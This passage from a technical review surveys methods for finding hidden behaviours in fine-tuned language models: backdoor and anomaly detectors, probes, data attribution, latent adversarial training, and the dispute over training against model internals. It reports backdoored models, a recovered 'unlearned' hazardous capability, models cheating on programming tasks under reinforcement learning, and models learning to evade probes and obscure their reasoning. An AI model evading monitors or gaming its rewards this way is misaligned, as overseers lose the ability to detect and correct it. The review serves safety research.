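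The false-alarm rate should fall as the model processes more conversations. After n − 1 conversations, the next one has at most a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and at most the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this bound is 4%, and the measured rates were lower.

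The test used nine types of backdoored Llama 2 model that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. In eight, the method flagged 93–100% of triggered completions, with false alarms on 0.2–0.7% of ordinary conversations. In the ninth it flagged 67%, although the paper's summary gives a range of 93–100% for all nine. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method still flagged only 70% of completions when they repeated the training with rarer words.

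The method also flagged completions about subjects that models had been trained to "unlearn". It flagged 91% of those about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of those about harmful content in another, but only 36% in Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

The method can also use the directions to remove what fine-tuning added, by subtracting an activation's component along any direction in which it is unusual. For Zephyr-RMU, this raised accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning. This required narrowing the normal ranges, which raised the false-alarm rate to 8.5%. The same treatment failed on the Harry Potter model, which then attributed the books to R.L. Stine.

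The recovery in Zephyr-RMU is evidence that directions derived from the weights alone can control a fine-tuned behaviour. But in this case they removed a safeguard, which made the model more dangerous.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to look for unknown habits in three ordinary chat models. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Emoji were mentioned in 26 summaries for Qwen 2.5, one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Like OpenAI's goblins, this habit arose without anyone planting it.

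The summaries needed a lot of sorting. About half to two thirds of those for each model mentioned "multilingual", and many described only where the text had been cut off. Some directions also mixed unrelated subjects. One end of a direction in Llama included Chinese political writing, programming help and explanations of Japanese. Training against a direction like that could impair all three.

### A matched reference or a trusted explanation

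Developers who lack the earlier weights can try to build a substitute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. A large difference between the two models' activations on a new prompt suggests a hidden behaviour.

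One of their test models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. On prompts that triggered this, the difference between the models was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A developer probably wouldn't have such prompts, so the more relevant result is the 3.7 standard deviations measured on similar prompts that don't trigger the behaviour. For two of the other three backdoors that the researchers trained themselves, that figure was less than one standard deviation.

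They also ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. A measure of ranking quality, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first, was 0.78 for the Harry Potter model, compared with 0.18 for random order. For a sleeper agent with an arbitrary tag as its trigger, it was 0.40, compared with 0.17 for random order. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, although they emphasise that the model that wrote the prompts did not know the triggers. A developer's own collection may not contain any such groups. If it does, the top of the list gives a reader some idea of what the hidden behaviour is about, unlike an alarm alone.

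Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, come closer to Christiano's original question. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and measure how each change affects the loss on trusted examples and on the model's own answer to a new input. If the answer depends on the same computation as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation raises an alarm. They report an AUROC of at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor in language models. They avoid using activations because people who know how a detector works can sometimes make a model's activations look normal.

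Other detectors aim to reduce the computation needed for monitoring. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reuses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller draft model propose tokens for the main model to verify. The detector requires no extra model computation, but like Keenan and colleagues' method, it returns an alarm rather than a direction.

### Most alarms are false when the fault is rare

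A detector with good test results can still produce mostly false alarms in use, because real faults may be much rarer than the ones in a test. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 inputs, and a detector catches 90% of faults and raises false alarms on 1% of normal inputs. In a million inputs, the numbers are:

- 100 inputs have the fault, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 inputs are normal, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

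Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are genuine, so a reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged inputs for each real fault. Even a detector that caught every fault and had a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the lowest that Zhong and Raghunathan report on ordinary conversations, would produce about 20 false alarms for each genuine one. For half the alarms to be genuine at 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%.

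The false-alarm rate can also change with the inputs. For one backdoored model in the Zhong and Raghunathan tests, it was 0.78% on conversations like those used to set the ranges and 1.30% on prompts from a different collection.

### From flagged inputs to a direction

An unusual input may be harmless, so detecting an anomaly is not enough reason to train against it. In one of the quirky datasets, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy, trusted questions but "false" for more than 99% of the hard test questions. Normal test inputs were therefore unusual too, and the detectors averaged 0.524 on Mistral, close to chance.

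A detector may also miss an unwanted habit because the habit is common. If a model already flatters its users when developers collect the trusted inputs, the activations that accompany flattery count as normal. The detector would then be more likely to flag a blunt answer than a flattering one. Comparing the model with an earlier version avoids this problem if the earlier version lacked the habit.

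The Mahalanobis distance also doesn't indicate the direction in which an activation differs from the average. In the two-dimensional example, the points (0, 2), (0, −2) and (8, 0) all have a distance of 4 but lie in different directions. Training a model to reduce this distance would push all three towards the average, whatever made them unusual, so it would discourage rare but useful answers along with faulty ones.

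Clustering the flagged inputs could turn alarms into candidate directions. The first step is to divide each number by its normal standard deviation, which is 2 for the first number and 0.5 for the second. Suppose the detector has flagged five activations:

| Flagged activation | After division | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 2.0) | (0.1, 4.0) | A |
| (−0.2, 2.1) | (−0.1, 4.2) | A |
| (0.0, 1.9) | (0.0, 3.8) | A |
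| (8.0, 0.1) | (4.0, 0.2) | B |
| (8.2, −0.1) | (4.1, −0.2) | B |

The original activations in cluster A have an average of (0, 2). Subtracting the trusted average, (0, 0), and scaling the result to length 1 gives the candidate direction (0, 1), with the unusual inputs on the positive side. The same calculation for cluster B gives (1, 0). A reader might find that the texts in A contain the fault and those in B are just long legal documents.

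There is some evidence that faulty inputs can be separated from normal ones along a single direction in a model's activations. EleutherAI's "quantum entropy" detector uses unlabelled test inputs as well as trusted ones. It rescales the test activations by the variation among trusted inputs, finds the direction in which they still vary most, and combines the distance along that direction with the Mahalanobis distance. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, better than the Mahalanobis distance alone on both models. For questions about city populations, a plot of Mistral's middle-layer activations showed that the direction of greatest variation separated faulty inputs from normal ones. The direction of second-greatest variation separated easy questions from hard ones, a difference that someone would have to recognise as harmless. For sentiment, neither direction separated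 faulty inputs from normal ones.

Those tests included many faulty inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan looked for the directions of greatest variation in a backdoored model's activations. These directions separated the triggered prompts from 626 others when there were 313 triggered prompts, but not when there were only ten. Ten of 636 is 1.6%, which is more than in the base-rate example, where 0.9% of the alarms were genuine. Clustering might work better than this if the genuine alarms lie close together and the false ones are scattered, but a developer would probably need a lower false-alarm rate or a more common fault.

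Keenan and colleagues' method can also form the groups, by comparing how changes to the weights affect each pair of inputs rather than comparing activations. In an image classifier, this separated images with a backdoor trigger from images altered to fool the classifier and from unfamiliar images. Keenan and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that the method can distinguish several backdoored behaviours in a language model. A developer could then get a direction from each group by comparing its average activation with that of normal inputs on the same subject.

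## From a discovered direction to a training signal

A candidate direction from a crosscoder, an SAE comparison or a cluster of alarms usually has no description, threshold or labelled examples. Developers can get all three by using the direction to find answers worth reading, working out which behaviour those answers share, and fitting an ordinary probe to examples of that behaviour. The training objective doesn't have to include the original direction.

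### The conversion, step by step

The behaviour and figures in this example are invented. A company fine-tunes a model to help customers with purchases and paperwork. Nobody has noticed that the model now sometimes creates false urgency, for example by telling a customer to renew a policy today when the date doesn't matter. The developers use an SAE to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, find a latent that has become stronger, and investigate it.

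1. They score 100,000 logged answers by projecting each token's activation onto the latent's direction. They rank the answers once by their average score and once by their highest. A 200-token answer with ten pushy tokens that score 6, and zero elsewhere, averages only 0.3. A 20-token answer that scores 1 throughout would rank above it by average but below it by maximum.

2. They read the 50 highest answers, the 50 lowest and 50 random ones. Of the highest, 20 mention real deadlines, 10 respond to emergencies such as chest pain, 14 contain false urgency, and 6 are advertisements that a user asked for. The lowest are unhurried explanations.

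3. They conclude that the direction tracks urgency in general, and that only false urgency is unwanted. Training against the direction itself might discourage the model from telling somebody with chest pain to call an ambulance.

4. They collect more examples. The 14 they have all score highly on the original direction, so a probe fitted to these alone might largely reproduce it. They therefore write requests with no deadline, sample the model's answers and label those with false urgency as positives. They then add a real deadline to each request and label the justified warnings as negatives.

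5. They fit a probe and test it on new requests. It separates false urgency from calm answers with an AUROC of 0.98, but from justified urgency with only 0.60. They add more justified warnings to the negatives and fit it again.

6. They steer with the new probe's direction. Adding it to the earlier model should produce false urgency. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model should remove false urgency but leave the advice about chest pain intact. Random directions of the same length serve as a control.

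7. They train against the probe and refit it on the labelled answers after every step. Their prompts include real emergencies as well as routine paperwork. Afterwards they count both false urgency and missing warnings, and read the answers, since disrupted text could also satisfy the probe.

Every step after the third depends on how the readers describe the behaviour. If they had called it "pushy sales talk", they would have collected examples about purchases and perhaps missed the paperwork cases. The labelled test in the fifth step would not have revealed the mistake, because its labels would have been based on the same description.

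### Probes from a handful of examples

A search for a rare behaviour may turn up fewer than 14 examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, fitted several kinds of probe with as few as one to ten positive examples. The probes were fitted to recognise spam from the activations of Gemma 2 9B and to recognise dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B.

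They compared balanced sets, which had as many negatives as positives, with imbalanced sets, which had 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for honesty. For the five best kinds of probe, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were only 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for honesty.

A simple calculation suggests why the benefit of adding negatives is limited. Suppose a probe's direction is the average of the positives minus the average of the negatives, and individual activations have variance σ² along some irrelevant axis. With five positives and five negatives, the variance of the estimated difference along that axis is σ²/5 + σ²/5 = 0.4σ². With 1,750 negatives it falls to about 0.2σ², and adding more cannot reduce it further than that because the five positives alone contribute 0.2σ². With 100 of each, the variance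 is already only 0.02σ².

The linear probes also used a weighted loss, which gives the positives and the negatives the same total influence. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts 350 times as much as each negative, so a single mislabelled positive could badly harm the probe. Hidden positives among the negatives matter less when they are rare. If 1% of ordinary answers contain the behaviour, they make up only 1% of the negatives' weight. For a common habit such as flattery, developers would have to check the negatives or take them from an earlier model that lacked the habit.

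Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write extra spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Expanding them tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. The researchers suspect that the probes began to recognise the style of the generated text, and when they read it they found that some messages were very similar. The same problem could arise in the fourth step of the conversion if hundreds of examples are generated from a one-sentence description.

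The results are encouraging for a first detector, but Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model. When probes fitted on emails were tested on text messages, the extra negatives barely changed the AUROC and slightly lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. The experiments also tested probes only as detectors. Probe-guided training pushes the model to exploit the probe's errors, so a probe that ranks held-out texts well may still be too crude to train against. It is safer to use a probe fitted on ten positives to find a hundred more likely positives for people to label.

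### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Instead of training against a direction, developers can use it to find and edit the data that taught the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri did this for the harmful compliance they found in OLMo 2. For a prompt p, let r₀ be the answer from the checkpoint before preference training and r₁ the answer from the one after. Their behaviour vector is

v = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀),

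where ā is the average activation over the answer's tokens. They compute both averages with the earlier checkpoint, so the vector reflects the difference between the texts and not a change in how the model represents them. Each training pair's score is the cosine similarity between v and the pair's own difference, preferred minus rejected.

Suppose v = (3, 4). A training pair with the difference (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96, so training on it should encourage the behaviour. A pair with the difference (4, −3) scores zero. Swapping the labels on the first pair changes its difference to (−4, −3) and its score to −0.96, so training on it should then discourage the behaviour. This fits the finding that swapping labels reduced harmful answers more than deleting the same pairs did, since deletion only removes the encouragement.

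Xiao and Aranguri also steered the earlier checkpoint with their vector. This made it comply with harmful requests, but only when they came with a formatting instruction, as in the original behaviour. They then removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the preference training, which lowered the rate of harmful answers to 2.9%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead of removing them lowered it to 1.7%. The answers in the training pairs came from 20 language models, and leaving out the four worst models' answers reduced the behaviour by 84%.

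Scoring all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for a language-model judge. The other two methods did better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs. The $30 estimate also excludes the cost of building the vector. To find 150 suitable prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 and sampled 100 answers per prompt from each checkpoint, both with and without the formatting instruction, for a total of 3.2 million answers.

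This route avoids the evasion problem, because the vector only selects data and the model never trains against it. It also gives developers another way to interpret a direction. In the illustration, the highest-scoring training pairs might be sales emails in which the pushier version was preferred, which would explain the false urgency better than the answers do. But this route requires access to the training data and the budget to repeat a training stage, and it works only if that stage taught the behaviour.

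### Directions that act during fine-tuning

Developers can also use a direction to control what a model learns without changing its training data. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. According to Xiao and Aranguri, developers can use these vectors to predict how fine-tuning will change a model's personality and to help limit the change, and the position of the training data along a vector correlates strongly with the resulting behaviour. However, somebody has to specify the trait before developers can use the method.

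*BLOCK-EM* (2026) starts from a set of SAE latents that its researchers had causally linked to emergent misalignment. During fine-tuning, the researchers run the current model and a frozen copy of the original on the same inputs and compare the strengths of these latents. They add a penalty only when a latent moves past its original strength in the direction associated with misalignment. For example, if higher strength is associated with misalignment and the original strength is 1, a rise to 3 incurs a penalty but a fall to 0.5 does not. The ordinary fine-tuning loss also applies, so the model can still learn from the data.

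This comes close to connecting discovery to training, although the causal tests require somebody to recognise misalignment. It also uses a fixed set of latents, much like the frozen probes that models evaded, but here the model may have less reason to evade them. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) points out that an intervention has to be very robust if a model can only do well on its task by breaking it. If the model can learn the task in a harmless way, the intervention only has to make the harmful way less attractive. He says this seems to have worked to some extent with concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted directions from a model's activations while it trains.

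Developers who discover a behaviour after fine-tuning could therefore go back to the earlier checkpoint and repeat the fine-tuning with the responsible latents blocked. In the illustration, the model could learn to help with paperwork without learning to hurry people. The effect does not always last, though, since the misalignment in *BLOCK-EM* can return with longer training.

### Latent adversarial training

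A rival approach skips the search. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tried to remove hidden faults without knowing what they were or having inputs that triggered them. Ordinary adversarial training looks for small changes to an input that make a model fail, then trains the model to withstand them. Latent adversarial training instead makes the changes to the activations at one layer.

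Split the model into an early part f, which turns an input x into activations, and a later part g, which turns the activations into an output. If y is the correct output and L the loss, the objective is

minimise over the weights: the sum over examples of max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximisation finds the change δ, no longer than ε, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the correct output. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), the loss rises fastest along (0.6, −0.8), and ε is 0.5. A single step moves the activation to (2.3, 0.6), and the model then trains to answer correctly from there. In practice, the researchers use several such steps and keep each component of the activation within the range seen in the current batch.

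The argument for this method is that a hidden fault may depend on a trigger that developers would never find among all possible inputs. Activations have fewer relevant ways to vary, so disturbing them might set off the same faulty computation without the trigger. Developers could then train the model to suppress that computation.

To test this, Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training or random disturbances of the activations. For the text models, ordinary adversarial training disturbed the vectors that represent the input tokens. They then tested the models against the backdoors and against types of attack not used in training.

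The largest gains came from an image classifier. The researchers measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training, for both new attacks and backdoors triggered by an added image patch. For backdoors triggered by natural image features, the advantage was 1.5%. For a classifier of violent text, the advantage was about 1% for both attacks and backdoors.

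Results were mixed for text generation, the case closest to the unwanted behaviours of chat models. The researchers first trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, along with the backdoors, and then on 10,000 desirable examples alone. On one dataset, latent training reduced the probability of undesirable text more than ordinary adversarial training did, but it was worse at removing the backdoors. On another, it was better at removing the backdoors, and the methods made little difference to the probability of undesirable text. With some settings, all three methods made the backdoors more entrenched.

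Casper and colleagues found the method less predictable than ordinary adversarial training. It is sensitive to the choice of layer, and there is no principled way to choose ε. They tried several layers and chose one that gave good ordinary performance and robustness. This weakens the claim that the method needs no knowledge of the fault, because a developer who doesn't know the fault has no robustness score to guide that choice. The largest model they tested had 7 billion parameters, and they did not test jailbreaks.

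The objective also trains the model to produce outputs treated as correct, and these may contain the unwanted habit. OpenAI's goblins came from answers that the reward signal had scored highly. Latent adversarial training on those answers would have taught the model to produce goblins even when its activations were perturbed. The method seems better suited to faults that are absent from the clean data, such as backdoors, than to habits that training rewards. It also gives developers no description of what it removed, so they can't check whether it worked on a fault they didn't know about.

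*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version of latent adversarial training that aims the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours. Developers therefore need to know what to look for again. They might be able to use a candidate direction for this by pushing activations along it during training and requiring the model to answer normally anyway, but they would first have to establish what the direction represents.

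### The dispute over training on internals

Some people who work on AI safety think developers should not use a model's internals in training. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued this in a March 2025 essay on what he called "the most forbidden technique". *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique* quotes him as saying that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method by which the model produced it or on the technique they use to analyse that method. His reason is that developers need the analysis to notice when the model misbehaves, and training on it teaches the model to obscure its thinking, so they lose sight of misbehaviour when they most need to see it.

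The dispute resumed in early 2026 over Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* describes a long-term aim of predicting what a model would learn from each piece of data and intervening to change what it learns. Critics feared that Goodfire would help leading AI developers train on internals. The company has a commercial interest in how the dispute is resolved.

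Nanda, who has worked on such methods, argues for studying whether they are safe, though he does not claim that developers should use them on their most capable models. Some goals may be easier to specify through a model's internals than through its outputs, such as whether it behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. All training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Some people want to reserve interpretability for a final test, but he doubts that it is reliable enough for that yet.

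*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a possible benefit. Removing the directions behind refusals raised the harmfulness score of ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07. Those models had not learned to refuse, so there was little refusal behaviour to remove.

Nanda is more worried about probes that developers regularly refit than about frozen ones. If a model evades a frozen probe, developers can probably fit another afterwards, but repeated refitting might push the model towards representations that no probe can read. He accepts that refitting would probably make the training more effective, and the version that worked in the harmfulness and honesty experiments did use refitting. Newly fitted probes still worked after those runs, which is evidence against his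 concern, but the runs lasted at most 50 steps, and longer or stronger training could have a different result.

A critic who replied to Nanda stressed that developers need a detector they keep out of training. If they train against internals and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, an obvious explanation is that the internals have become harder to read. The critic also expected companies to adopt any useful method and keep using it until somebody proves that it hides misbehaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that interpretability consists of many techniques, so training might break linear probes but leave non-linear ones or activation oracles intact, and other researchers could check.

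*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a review of experiments, takes a position between these. It adopts AI risk writer Daniel Kokotajlo's rule that developers may train against some measures of alignment if they keep others, uncorrelated with those, for validation. The review also distinguishes two ways of training against a probe. In probe-guided fine-tuning, the optimiser can calculate how to change the activations to lower the probe's score. In standard reinforcement learning, the score is only part of a reward, and the optimiser makes highly rewarded answers more likely without calculating a gradient through the probe. The model can still learn to write text that misleads the probe, but it has no direct incentive to represent the same text differently.

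The rule seems sensible but is hard to apply, because it is hard to measure how correlated two detectors are. Two probes fitted to the same labels at neighbouring layers might fail together. A crosscoder and a comparison of written answers have less in common, but training that makes a behaviour rarer would make it harder to find with either method.

### Whether the search would succeed again

Most of the evidence that models remain monitorable comes from labelled probes. For unknown behaviours, developers also need to know whether the tool that found the behaviour would find it or a similar one again after training, and a labelled probe that still works does not show this.

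Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and half the texts contain the unwanted behaviour. The first number depends on the subject of the text and has a variance of 25. The second is 20 units higher in texts with the behaviour and has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group, so its total variance is about 100. An unsupervised tool that finds the direction of greatest variation returns the second number, and the developers discover the behaviour. Now suppose training reduces the gap from 20 units to 1. The variance of the second number falls to 0.26, and the tool returns the subject of the text instead. A newly fitted probe can still separate the two groups almost perfectly, because the gap is ten times the standard deviation, but fitting it requires texts that the developers have already sorted.

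A probe fitted on labelled examples can also miss behaviour that another labelled probe detects. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* describes an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which reinforcement learning led models to cheat on programming tasks. General deception probes, fitted on other subjects, fell from an AUROC of about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 on the cheating. A new probe fitted on examples of the cheating reached 1.00, so the information was still there, but developers could have read it only if they already had such examples. The general probes failed even though training included no penalty from a probe, so ordinary training may also make a model harder to search.

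A direct test would start with a model whose unwanted behaviour is known to the experimenters but not to the people searching for it. The experimenters would record where the behaviour ranks among a tool's candidates, partially suppress it with probe-guided training, and have a new team repeat the search. The suppression should be partial because a tool should find nothing if the behaviour is gone. The experimenters should also compare the result with the same search on a model in which another method has made the behaviour equally rare, since rarity alone makes a behaviour harder to find.

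Even a tool like OLMo 2's clustering may not be reliable the first time. Xiao and Aranguri report in their paper that the clusters reappeared in different random samples, but in their account for Goodfire they say they do not claim that clustering alone would identify the specific behaviour again. The relevant clusters mixed requests that had formatting instructions with ordinary harmful requests, so a reader might have noticed the compliance but missed its trigger.

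The conversion procedure offers the search tool some protection, because the developers use the tool once, to choose what to read, and then train the model against a probe fitted later. The protection weakens if they repeatedly search and suppress until the tool returns nothing they recognise as unwanted. Each round removes only the faults the tool can find, so a search that finds nothing unwanted becomes less informative. Developers would learn more by running the final search with a different kind of tool that had played no part in the earlier rounds.
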